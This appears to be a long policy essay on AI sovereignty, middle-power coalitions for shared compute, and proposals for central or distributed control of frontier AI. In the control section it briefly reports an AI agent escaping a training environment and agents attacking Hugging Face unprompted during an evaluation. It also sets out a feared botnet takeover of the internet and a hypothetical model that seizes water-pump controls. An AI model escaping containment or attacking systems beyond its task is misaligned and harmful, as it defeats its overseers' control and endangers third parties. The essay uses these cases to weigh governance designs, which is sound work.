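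The panel's critics had little to fear from its first report, which contains no policy recommendations. Its chairs thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. All 193 member states could attend the Dialogue in Geneva in July, and the United States sent a White House adviser who spoke about adoption and economic growth. In the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This is consistent with governments understanding sovereignty mainly as having the technology. The Assembly has so far provided for only one more session of the Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

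The AI summits outside the UN show a similar pattern. At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Vice-President JD Vance warned in his speech there that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry.

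Both signed the declaration in New Delhi a year later, as did China. It opens with the principle of welfare and happiness for all and calls for cooperation under seven headings, or "chakras" (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). The Indian government's announcement listed respect for national sovereignty alongside international cooperation. Its commitments are voluntary, so Kratsios could endorse the declaration in the same week that he told the summit the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. China's delegates could endorse it as a statement of non-interference.

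### Does the shared word prevent binding rules?

These texts suggest that a shared vocabulary of sovereignty helps coalitions form but leaves them unable to agree on binding rules. Governments sign because each can interpret "sovereignty" in its own way, and later find that they have agreed on nothing enforceable. New Delhi fits this claim well, but several other cases do not.

Pax Silica is evidence against the first half of that claim. Its founders formed a coalition without using the word "sovereignty", because they shared the more concrete aim of securing supplies of chips and minerals.

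The second half faces more serious counterexamples. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* is a treaty that binds the states that ratify it. Its preamble rests on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and the United States, Britain, Israel and the EU all signed it in September 2024. It is weaker than it sounds, because governments may choose how to apply it to private companies and can exclude national security. But it shows that states with very different views of digital sovereignty can accept legal obligations on AI. Georgia signed it and later signed the WAICO agreement.

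The EU's AI Act is stricter and binds 27 countries, although France and Germany could not accept the Berlin Declaration's wording on openness without a footnote. They did not need to agree on what sovereignty means, because the EU has a legislature that can pass laws over a minority's objections and courts that can interpret them.

Governments can also make binding rules without a treaty or a common legislature. In 2023, after negotiations with the United States, Japan and the Netherlands each imposed legally binding restrictions on their companies' exports of advanced chip-making machines. The three governments agreed on which machines to restrict without having to agree on who should control technology in general.

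China promoted WAICO in the language of sovereignty, and the result is an agreement that states ratify, which Pax Silica has not produced. However, the ministry has described only the creation of an organisation with aims and a headquarters. Its description includes no obligation for members to test models or to refrain from cutting off another member's supply.

The claim is therefore right about some summit declarations but wrong about the cause. A vague word makes it easy to sign a text that requires little, but governments choose such texts because they do not want to be bound. Washington would oppose UN governance just as firmly if nobody at the UN had ever mentioned sovereignty. The binding agreements named a specific object, such as a type of machine, or relied on institutions that could settle disagreements later. A promise not to cut off a member without notice would be a fair test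 for the coalitions of 2026, because it is specific and would constrain the supplier. Neither Pax Silica's founding text nor the official summary of WAICO's contains such a promise.

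## Coalitions of middle powers

Canada has stayed out of Pax Silica, and its prime minister, Mark Carney, has become the best-known advocate of a different kind of coalition, made up of middle powers. These are countries that cannot match the United States or China in AI but can influence how others build, use or govern it. In January 2026 Carney told the Davos conference that countries would increasingly base their sovereignty on "the ability to withstand pressure". "Collective investments in resilience are cheaper than everyone building their own fortresses," he said, according to the transcript in the World Economic Forum's *Davos 2026* (2026). On AI, he wanted like-minded democracies to cooperate so that nobody could force them to choose between "hegemons and hyper-scalers", meaning dominant states and giant cloud companies.

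Middle powers can gain control over AI by sharing it, because they have little to start with. In June a Dutch ministry had no say in whether Fable 5 stayed available, so even one vote in six over a shared model would have given it more control. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI on its own, but that together they can preserve a real choice.

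Pooling can still leave a state dependent on its partners. In *Programmable Sovereignty*, García-Herrero and Dutta (2026) favour pooling but warn that a state supplying computing power on a partner's terms "has exchanged one external master for another". The dependence is greater when partners share a data centre, which the host can switch off, than when they share a trained model, because each partner can keep a complete copy at home that nobody can take back.

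### Chatham House's four approaches

*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a Chatham House research paper, recommends four approaches. A country can specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with one of the two AI superpowers, share sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several countries. The table matches each approach with the meaning of sovereignty it comes closest to assuming.

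| Approach | Example | Meaning of sovereignty |
|---|---|---|
| Specialise | The Netherlands, whose company ASML makes machines that advanced chip factories need | A narrow version of national capacity: controlling one layer so that others hesitate to cut off the rest |
| Align | The United Arab Emirates, which will host Stargate UAE | National capacity by the location test alone |
| Share | The European Union, whose members buy supercomputers together | The European meaning, with a group of states as the sovereign party |
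| Hedge | Japan, which combines American chips and clouds with Japanese-language models | The European freedom to choose and, with open-weight models, the open-source freedom to leave |

None of the four approaches aims at the self-reliance that Xi wants. All four are strategies for states, so the Māori or the Sámi would gain only what national governments chose to pass on. Alignment is the hardest to call sovereignty. The UAE, for example, bargained well and will get a very large data centre, but OpenAI and Oracle will operate it and must obey American orders. Governments can mix the approaches. The Netherlands specialises through ASML, shares through the EU and has joined Pax Silica.

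### Specialising in something others need

A country that makes something nobody else can make has something to bargain with. ASML has more than 95% of the market for extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on chips. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) gives less well-known examples. Germany and South Korea purify about 69% of the silicon for China, although China is the largest supplier of the raw material. Vietnam hopes to raise its share of the world's chip assembly, packaging and testing from 1% to 8% in ten years.

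This kind of leverage shrinks when a country uses it. Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea in 2019, and South Korea responded by building up its own suppliers. A stronger ally can also use the leverage for its own ends. The Netherlands agreed with Washington in 2023 to limit exports of chip-making machines, and the limits served American policy at least as much as Dutch policy.

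Liu, of Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, wants middle powers to link their specialities in small coalitions where each has roughly equal leverage. Her example is photonic chips, for which French, Israeli, American and Swedish companies supply different components. But partners who each make a different part depend on all the others. Suppose four partners each have an independent 5% chance of dropping out over ten years. The chance that at least one does, which stops production, is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. If each partner could make all the components, production would stop only if all four dropped out, which has a probability of 0.05⁴, or one in 160,000.

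Real partners would not drop out independently, because the United States could pressure all of them at once. Even so, a coalition of specialists has more bargaining power but is somewhat less reliable than one whose members can replace each other.

### Pooling compute

García-Herrero and Dutta start from what they call the N−2 problem, in which only two of the world's N states can hope to control the whole AI stack and the rest depend on them. Their answer, "programmable sovereignty", combines rules about how AI may behave with a deliberately small amount of jointly controlled compute. Rules alone were not enough in June, when none of the EU's digital laws could keep Fable 5 available. If a coalition lost access, García-Herrero and Dutta argue, it could move its critical work to a shared cluster, which they compare to a spare wheel, and negotiate for renewed access from a stronger position.

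García-Herrero and Dutta also scored seven economies on eleven layers of AI production and seven means of governing AI, such as data rules and independent testing. The EU leads on five of the seven means of governance but is weak on nine of the eleven layers of production. Taiwan dominates chip manufacturing but gets the lowest grade on every means of governance. They therefore propose combining European regulation, Taiwanese factories, South Korean memory chips, Japanese rules for sharing data and India's experience with public digital services.

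Proponents of a middle-power coalition cite Airbus as a precedent. Britain built the wings and Germany built fuselage sections under shared management. Coalition members would agree on how to handle data, audits, intellectual property and disputes before building anything. The proponents concede that Airbus's success was not typical.

A spare cluster is useful only if the coalition has a model to run on it. In June the coalition would have had to use an open-weight model, which could have taken over most office work but not Mythos 5's search for software flaws. The cluster's chips would probably be American, so the coalition could not easily buy more during a dispute with the United States.

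Europe already pools some of its compute. EuroHPC, an EU agency, combines European and national money to buy supercomputers and gives researchers and companies access to them. Its mandate has included the planned AI gigafactories since 20 January 2026, according to EuroHPC JU (2026).

### Buying together

Governments that buy together can ask for terms that a single ministry would not get, such as long notice before a supplier cuts off access or a copy of the model on their own machines. Carney said at Davos that Canada was forming buyers' clubs for critical minerals with G7 countries. In February, the EU signed an agreement that lets Canadian companies take part in defence purchases under its SAFE funding programme, as The Brussels Times' *EU's SAFE defence funding expands beyond Europe in landmark deal with Canada* reports.

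The Council of the EU has backed joint procurement agreements under which EuroHPC and national authorities buy compute time for AI. The text also mentions EuroHPC's other participating states "where applicable", which could allow Canada to take part.

Even a joint contract would have achieved little on 12 June, because Anthropic could not legally have kept a promise to foreign customers, no matter how many had signed. A copy of the model delivered beforehand would have kept running, but the US government could forbid such a delivery.

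### A joint frontier project

The most ambitious design is for middle powers to build a frontier model together. In the days after the June order, Leicht estimated in *The Moonshot* (2026) that this would cost about $500 billion over four years. He says he is not an expert on data centres and claims only that the figures are the right order of magnitude.

| Item | Estimate, in billions of dollars |
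|---|---|
| 3 million advanced chips in secure data centres | 275–300 |
| Energy subsidies, dividends and other payments to keep voters on side | 80 |
| Founders, researchers and engineers | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies and teams | 25 |
| Renting and taking over compute until the new data centres open | 25 |
| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 |
| Access to foreign AI coding agents | 3 |
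| Total | 486–511 |

The first members would be the EU, Canada and Australia, with an open invitation to Britain, Japan and South Korea. Other countries could pay for guaranteed access without getting a vote. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan and South Korea would reliably join, partly because they need American security guarantees. South Korea's absence would also be a problem for García-Herrero and Dutta, who count on its memory chips.

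A small group of founders would run the project like a private company. Each government would appoint a "czar" of ministerial rank to handle its relations with the project, but the czars would stay out of technical decisions. To discourage departures, members would commit most of the money and infrastructure at the start, and any member that left early would lose its investment. If all went well, the project could have a frontier model about two years after its launch.

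The coalition would need American chips, so Leicht proposes a "coercion shield". If Washington blocked chip sales, members would withhold the lithography machines and materials that American companies need. Leicht calls this highly risky, and it has become politically harder since he wrote. All six candidates except Canada have now signed the Pax Silica Declaration, so these five would be threatening the United States, which leads the coalition they joined to secure the same supply chain.

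Leicht also argues that a cheaper version would be pointless. If Washington cuts off access to the best models, a model some months behind them will not protect anyone. If it does not, middle powers can import the best ones. On this view, a second-best model never justifies a large public project. But the argument does not account for short or partial cut-offs like the one in June. An older model that nobody can withdraw is valuable during such a cut-off, and governments cannot know in advance which kind they will face. Leicht partly concedes this, since he thinks middle powers should encourage such models if ordinary economic policy is enough to do it.

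*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website that does not represent the organisation's official views, proposes that countries share the cost of training a model and then each run their own copy. No partner could take the finished model away from the others, but they would still need one another to train the next one.

Members would contribute money, machines or licences to a few core facilities. They could keep sensitive data at home by using federated learning, in which each site trains a shared model on its own data and sends the others only the resulting changes. France's national computing agency and the University of Bristol are working on this technique.

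Some of the essay's figures make the task look too easy. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, but that count includes people who have already moved to California. The essay puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, rising to several billion within a few years. Leicht's estimate is around a hundred times higher because he also counts experiments, salaries, data centres and the project's own AI agents. His accounting is right for a project that has to stay at the frontier, but a group that wanted one reliable model for its hospitals and courts could spend far less.

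Existing plans are closer to the second aim. JUPITER, EuroHPC's supercomputer in Germany, has 24,000 AI chips, less than 1% of Leicht's 3 million. The EU's five planned gigafactories would have about 500,000 in total.

### What governments have agreed

Since the Davos speech, middle powers have announced far more than they have signed. Most of the activity involves Canada. The EU and Canada launched an "Alliance for the Future" in Montreal on 30 October, but only three of its many technology measures had gone beyond proposals, according to *Europe and Canada Plot a Digital Alliance as US Ties Fray* (Scott, 2026).

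| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Canadian participation in SAFE (defence) | Signed in February and since concluded |
| Canadian membership of EuroHPC | In effect since 30 October |
| EU–Canada digital trade agreement | Negotiations concluded, not yet in force |
| EU–Canada competition agreement | Negotiations concluded |
| Canada–Germany Sovereign Technology Alliance | Launched, with joint investments announced |
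| Paris Call for AI safety and security | Joint declaration of 9 November |
| Shared AI infrastructure, new undersea cables, mutual recognition of AI safety assessments | Proposed |
| Canada as the EU's first "associate member" | Terms still to be settled |

EuroHPC is the only item that already gives anyone more compute. EuroHPC JU's *Canada Becomes the 39th Participating State of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking* (2026) presents Canada's membership as support for the EU's strategic autonomy, while the Canadian government announced it as part of an alliance for greater sovereignty. Both descriptions can be true as long as Canada and the EU want the same things from the supercomputers. McLauchlan (2026) reports in *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities* that the network has 14 supercomputers and that Canadians will have to apply for time on JUPITER. Canada's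 AI minister, Evan Solomon, is open to adding Canada's planned public supercomputer to the network, which would give Canada something to share in return.

*Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) defines true sovereignty as "the ability to live our lives as we choose" and says it requires secure access to semiconductors and AI, among other things. A country could meet this definition without owning any AI, but its sovereignty would then depend on how secure its access is. In their *Joint Statement* (2026), Canada and the European Union also plan joint work on "trusted and sovereign cloud and compute infrastructure", but the phrase doesn't specify which of them would be sovereign over it.

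Canada and Germany have been more specific, announcing investments in LawZero, a non-profit laboratory in Montreal that works on safer AI, and support for Cohere's growth after its merger with Aleph Alpha. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, calls the approach "sovereignty through partnership" in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada’s international AI partnerships* (2026). When he met Solomon, his Canadian counterpart, in November, though, they were still discussing how to build on the alliance.

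The Paris Call is broader and vaguer. Its signatories affirm a common responsibility for AI that is safe, secure and "widely available to all", according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). It can hardly be read as a call for independence from American AI, because Anthropic and OpenAI joined it alongside Mistral and Cohere, as Nichols (2026) reports in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

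Differences in domestic law may slow cooperation between middle powers. Canada has chosen targeted laws and issue-based coalitions over a comprehensive AI law, as its UN ambassador, David Lametti, explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* (2026). The EU has a comprehensive law, and the two will find it harder to recognise each other's safety assessments if they require different ones.

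### Three countries and one cluster

Three invented countries, Orland, Westmark and Corvia, want to share a cluster of 30,000 chips. Leicht's estimate implies a cost of about $95,000 per installed chip, so the cluster would cost about $2.85 billion, or $950 million per country. Orland wants to own computing power on its own soil. Westmark wants everyone to be free to run and change the models trained on the cluster. Corvia wants authority over the AI output that people in its territory see.

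If Orland hosted all 30,000 chips, the other two countries could lose access to all of them in a dispute with it. When each country owns and hosts 10,000, a partner that leaves takes only a third. Training across three sites is slower and more complicated, but Orland gets its own machines and the others don't have to depend on it.

| Clause | Orland (ownership) | Westmark (open weights) | Corvia (content) |
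|---|---|---|---|
| Each country owns and hosts 10,000 chips | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No country withdraws its chips without a year's notice | Yes, though this limits what it can do with its property | Yes | Yes |
| Each country receives a full copy of every joint model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Each country regulates public AI services on its territory | Yes | Yes, if people may still run the model themselves | Yes |
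| The members publish joint models under an open licence | Yes | Yes | Depends on what it means by authority |
| Any member can veto how a joint model treats political subjects | Perhaps | No | Yes |

They can sign the first four clauses at once. The second is the kind of promise missing from Pax Silica's founding text.

The fifth clause depends on what Corvia wants to control. If it only wants to regulate chatbots offered to its public, as China's rules on generative AI do, it can accept an open licence. If it wants to decide what the model itself can say, it cannot accept one, because anyone could download the model and retrain it. The sixth clause would give Corvia that power over the original model, but Westmark would refuse to sign.

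A voting rule would not settle this disagreement. Corvia would reject majority voting because Orland and Westmark could then publish a model over its objection, and Westmark would reject unanimity because Corvia could then block every release.

They could instead let each country decide, model by model, whether to lend its chips. If Corvia declined, a model that takes 60 days to train on all 30,000 chips would take about 90 on Orland's and Westmark's 20,000, assuming training time depends only on the number of chips. Corvia could use its own 10,000 to adapt a version for its schools and ministries. It could not easily keep the open version out of the country, whether or not it had joined the coalition.

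### Money, speed and free riding

Sceptics doubt that any such coalition can be large enough. Even together, the EU and Canada do not match the giant data centres in the United States, as Loupia (2026) notes in *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs* ("To carry more weight in AI against the United States, Europe opens its supercomputers"). Leicht's project would cost about $125 billion a year, a sixth of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend in 2026. He replies that those companies must serve billions of users, while the project would mostly do research and training at first. The EU, Canada and Australia could afford the sum, which is about half a per cent of their combined annual output. But Leicht himself writes that "in the real world, none of this will happen", because cautious governments would have to stake their finances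 on a technical bet.

Coalitions are also slow. The Commission announced its gigafactory fund in February 2025 and about a year later was still only calling for expressions of interest. South Korea, which had no partners to consult, was rethinking its target fourteen months after launching its national contest. Leicht's counterexample is the 2022 gas crisis, when Germany built liquefied gas terminals within ten months. But that was one government responding to an emergency, and the members of a coalition would first have to agree that they faced one.

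Liu objects more fundamentally to the belief that every dependence is a weakness to eliminate. She calls total self-reliance an illusion and warns that pursuing it can turn ordinary trade into a weapon. She is right that total self-reliance is out of reach, since even Leicht's project would not make its own AI chips. But her argument is against acting alone, and she recommends small coalitions herself. It does not apply to keeping a reserve, which is all García-Herrero and Dutta ask for. They say pooled compute would make dependence reversible but would not end it.

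Free riding is the hardest problem for supporters of these coalitions. A member that has built enough compute of its own could stop sharing it and still benefit from the coalition's weight in negotiations. García-Herrero and Dutta suggest binding commitments and shared measurements but admit that these may not be enough. Leicht's rule that members who leave early lose their investment would deter a member that had merely lost interest, but it would be less effective if Washington offered a member chips and data centres worth more than its stake.

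Open weights also tempt countries not to contribute, because they could download Orland and Westmark's model for free on the day of its release. The members would still have the chips, the experienced engineers and a say in the next model. Those benefits may be worth $950 million, but the members' finance ministers will question the expense when neighbouring countries get the model for free.

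## Central or distributed control of frontier AI

Orland, Westmark and Corvia could not agree on who should decide what happens to a model they had jointly funded. Governments and AI companies have a similar disagreement about the world's most capable models, and on 30 November 2026 they put forward three different answers. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a government agency that could block a company from training a model. OpenAI's leaders wanted developers to agree on limits among themselves. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called for international rules to keep humans in control of AI.

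Amodei and Burnham were both worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build even better ones. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). If the process speeds up further, a dangerous mistake could spread before anyone understood it, and whoever owned the leading model could quickly become very powerful. People who mainly fear such a mistake tend to want fewer people to control the technology, while those more worried about the owner's power tend to want control spread more widely.

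### Four kinds of control

Control of frontier AI can be central or distributed in four respects:

- Development: who trains the models.
- Possession of weights: who has a copy of the trained parameters.
- Power to permit or stop: who can forbid a training run, a release or continued use.
- Inspection: who can examine a model and the way its developer trains it.

Different organisations often build, inspect and have the power to stop the same AI system. In June, one company had developed Fable 5 and held the only copy of its weights, while the US government had the power to stop it. Britain's AI Security Institute had inspected the model in advance but had no copy of it and no say over it. In banking, thousands of companies compete under a single national supervisor, so the business is distributed but inspection is central.

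Control can also be central within a country but distributed across the world. If 20 governments each set up an agency that could block training, every developer would answer to one agency at home, but no agency would have authority over all developers.

| Proposal | Development | Weights | Power to permit or stop | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single international project | One project | The project, or each member | The members jointly | The members |
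| Amodei's plan | Several companies | Each company | A national agency | The agency, licensed testers and evaluators inside the companies |
| OpenAI's proposal | Several companies | Each company | The companies, by agreement | Unspecified |
| Manchester Compact | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unspecified | Independent experts |
| Rival national developers | At least one in each leading country | Each developer | Each government | Each government |
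| Open release | Anyone with enough compute | Everyone | Nobody, after release | Anyone, usually without the training data |

### A "CERN for AI"

European countries founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954 and have shared the cost of its machines ever since. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* cites CERN, Airbus and the fusion reactor ITER as precedents for a joint AI project. The essay compares training a model to writing a book, and running the model to printing copies. Under its plan, a central project would develop the model and the participating countries would hold copies of it.

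That project would add one developer to the existing ones. It would reduce their number only if its members stopped building models separately. Even then, most of the field would remain outside the project, because by the essay's figures American companies and China together control nearly 90% of the world's AI compute. A project that centralised development would need both the United States and China as members, and both would have to give up their lead over other countries.

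CERN is a poor template for this stronger version. Its founding convention requires it to publish its results, which is harmless for measurements of the Higgs boson, but a project that trained a model too dangerous to release would need secrecy, guards and rules about who may use it. It would be closer to a weapons laboratory. The Trillion Parameter Consortium, which the essay gives as a working example, avoids this problem because its aims are modest. Its members, including American laboratories, pool their expertise to build very large models for science and engineering, but it does not govern anyone else's models.

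Leicht proposes a project for middle powers that would compete with American companies rather than replace them, with the work spread over several cities. This would help attract researchers and reduce the risk of having everything in one jurisdiction, but it would also create more sites to protect against theft.

### Amodei's plan: national power to block training

Anthropic had already said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) goes further and outlines a five-part law. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) summarises most of the details.

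Developers would have to assess the risks of every frontier model from the start of training or internal use, because a model can go wrong or be stolen before release. Government agencies, or testers they license, would test models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks, and the government could block a training run as well as a release. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with the same access as employees. Developers would have to wait before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. A qualified agency would hold back any model that passed a capability threshold without adequate safeguards. Parekh describes these measures together as close to a licence to train.

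Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. This would greatly improve on the June order, which gave Anthropic no hearing or appeal. He would also leave some power outside the federal agency. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his view that American states should be free to go further "in most areas" and that obeying the law should not protect a company from lawsuits. According to Parekh, Amodei intends the same principles to apply to laws outside the United States.

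The waiting period has attracted the most criticism. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14 for itself, as an experiment it may extend. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds 14 days absurdly short. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude models will follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would then add 12 weeks in total, compared with roughly 12 to 18 months if each wait lasted 60 to 90 days.

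Häggström is right that 12 weeks is very little time to solve problems that researchers have worked on for years. But the short wait also supports Amodei's case for a law. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him as writing that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If only one company waited 90 days after each model, it could soon fall behind, while a law that made them all wait would leave their order roughly unchanged.

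Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic helps create this pressure by racing. Amodei argues that a leading company can pull competitors towards safer practices, but he admits that leading also speeds up the field and that a company in second place could have some of the same influence. Neither admission weakens the case for his proposed law, which would be just as useful if a less cautious company led.

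### OpenAI's proposal: limits agreed between developers

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, want "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", as quoted in *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026). These limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Altman and Brockman also want developers to pass each capability threshold only after showing that their safeguards are sufficient.

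The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a text one token at a time and gives a probability, p, to the token that actually comes next. Over N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p)

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better.

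Companies could not just compare their own perplexity scores, because the scores depend on each model's tokenizer. Suppose two models predict a paragraph equally well, each giving the whole paragraph a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. A model whose tokenizer splits the paragraph into 20 tokens has a perplexity of 2⁵, or 32. A model whose tokenizer splits it into 25 has a perplexity of 2⁴, or 16, and appears twice as good. Measuring per character would fix this, but companies would also need test texts that none of them had trained on. Someone would have to keep those texts secret and run the tests, which is already a form of central inspection.

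Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI's Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They do say that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That is a sensible criterion, but a company under commercial pressure should not be the only judge of whether it has been met. OpenAI reports that it suspended work on its strongest models because an agent escaped from a training environment in September. Downes therefore goes slightly too far in calling the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits, although a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes.

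OpenAI prefers several developers to one. In its *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman write that competition gives people choice and "helps prevent a concentration of power". An agreement between competitors to limit their products could weaken that protection and may also be illegal. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are legally challenging and would need government support.

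The US government has so far supported a milder agreement. In September President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

### The Manchester Compact

In 2027, Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China and the European Union. Andy Burnham wants to use the presidency to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI, with Britain as an honest broker, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026).

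*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. AI must do what "we" want, and we must be able to notice failures and intervene. Developers must be open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public must be able to trust that AI serves good purposes and is kept from bad actors.

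The meaning of the first guardrail depends heavily on who "we" refers to. If the developer must be able to step in, most companies with closed models already comply in part. If each government must be able to step in, the Compact would require laws like Amodei's. If governments must be able to step in abroad, almost no state would sign. Burnham says that "elected governments serving the public" must shape AI's future. This suggests national authority, but the phrase would be awkward in a text China is meant to sign.

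The announcement does not mention penalties or a body to enforce the guardrails. Britain's AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Britain is also offering other countries its testing expertise. This offer may matter more than the Compact, because governments can accept help with testing without giving anyone authority over them.

### National rivals and open release

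The remaining proposals involve less design. Under the first, each country that can afford it builds and regulates its own frontier models, so nobody has authority over the whole field. This is close to the present arrangement between the United States and China, and South Korea's planned $3.5 billion programme would add a third country. The second, open release, spreads the models much further, because anyone who can download the weights can have them. Most open-source advocates would also keep development distributed, but a single international project could openly release everything it trained.

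### The argument for central control

The case for bringing frontier AI under one authority runs as follows.

1. A failure of a frontier model in one country could do great harm in others.
2. Those other countries cannot prevent the harm by regulating their own developers.
3. Inspectors can more easily verify that developers follow safety rules when there are fewer developers.
4. Therefore states should pool their authority over frontier AI and allow only one developer, or very few.

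The risks clearly cross borders. In July, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation without being asked to, though they did minimal damage. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His timing may be wrong, but a botnet can use computers in any country.

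Countries without frontier developers can partly protect themselves by repairing their software and preparing their hospitals. But these defenses will be imperfect, and attackers need only one way in, so the second premise is mostly true.

The claim about verification is true of developers that inspectors know about. If one project has a monopoly, however, inspectors also have to look for developers who are breaking the ban. Finding them is easier for now because most of the necessary chips are in large data centres in a few countries, but it will become harder if training gets cheaper. DeepSeek and Mistral have already built models close to the leading ones while spending less, according to *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* When several companies train similar models, one company's tests can also reveal a danger that another has missed, and a monopoly removes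 this source of information.

These premises support pooling inspection and the power to stop training, but they give little reason to have a single developer do the training. Aircraft cross borders and sometimes crash in other countries, and governments deal with this by agreeing on safety standards, without merging Boeing and Airbus. A single developer would be justified if competition made safety rules impossible to enforce, which is possible but would need separate evidence.

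### The argument for distributed control

Opponents of central control reason in a parallel way.

1. Anyone with sole control of the most capable AI could dominate everyone else.
2. People whose power nobody can check eventually abuse it.
3. When several parties have comparable AI, each can resist or expose abuse by the others.
4. Therefore frontier capability should spread to many holders.

The danger of domination depends on how much better the best models are than the next best. Leicht considers a future in which the owners of frontier systems become as powerful as any nation and threaten the state's monopoly on violence. Sole control would be frightening in such a world, but much less so if rivals were only a few months behind and the lead had little military value.

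History amply supports the claim about abuse, although "eventually" gives no timescale. Defenders of an international project can reply that its council would have many members who check one another. This is a fair reply if the members have different interests and can see what the project is doing, but it fails if one state hosts the machines, employs the engineers and supplies the chips.

The weakest claim for distributed control is that the holders of frontier AI would check one another. Such checks work reasonably well against cyberattacks, because a defender can use a similar model to find and fix a flaw before an attacker exploits it. They work badly against biological weapons. If ten groups can design a dangerous pathogen, any of them could cause an outbreak, and one group's ability to design a pathogen does not stop another from releasing one. Even where mutual checks work, they may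 protect only the holders. Two governments with equally powerful AI could deter each other from attacking while each used its own model to watch its citizens.

This argument also doesn't fully support its conclusion, because power can be divided without increasing the number of dangerous models. One company could train a model, an agency could permit its release, a court could review the agency, and outside evaluators could report on all of them. This would address much of the worry about abuse while keeping the weights in one place.

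So a person could accept most of both arguments and support many developers under common inspection. The arguments conflict mainly over model weights, because an authority with the power to recall every copy of a dangerous model could abuse it to recall every copy of a useful one.

### A model found dangerous after release

Suppose a developer releases a model called Heron. Three weeks later, a researcher finds that a short series of prompts makes it take control of the pumps in municipal waterworks. Attackers could learn the technique within days.

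If Heron runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can withdraw it in an hour. Under Amodei's plan, an agency could probably order a withdrawal if the developer hesitated. An agreement like OpenAI's would leave the decision to the developer. With several national developers, each government could stop its own models but would have to persuade other governments to test theirs for the same ability. A single international project could act as fast as a company if its director had emergency powers, but it could take weeks if its members had to vote.

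If Heron's weights are public, nobody can withdraw the model. Websites can remove the file, and honest users may delete their copies, but one remaining copy is enough to make more. Safeguards in a later version do not affect the earlier one, and users can remove safeguards from their own copies. Waterworks would therefore have to repair their pumps before attackers reached them. Openness would help waterworks do this, because any engineer could study the flaw without permission.

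Testing a model before release is more valuable because release cannot be undone. Suppose a new model has a 1% chance of having a serious hidden danger, an extra month of testing would reveal such a danger half the time, and the delay would cost users $20 million in lost benefits.

| | Harm if the danger exists | Expected harm that testing prevents | Cost of waiting | Worth waiting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
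| Open weights | $10 billion | 0.01 × 0.5 × $10 billion = $50 million | $20 million | Yes |
| Hosted model that the developer can withdraw | $1 billion | 0.01 × 0.5 × $1 billion = $5 million | $20 million | No |

The figures are invented, but they illustrate why the same model might reasonably face a longer wait before an open release than before a hosted one. But if an existing open-weight model could already do the same thing, withholding Heron would prevent little extra harm.

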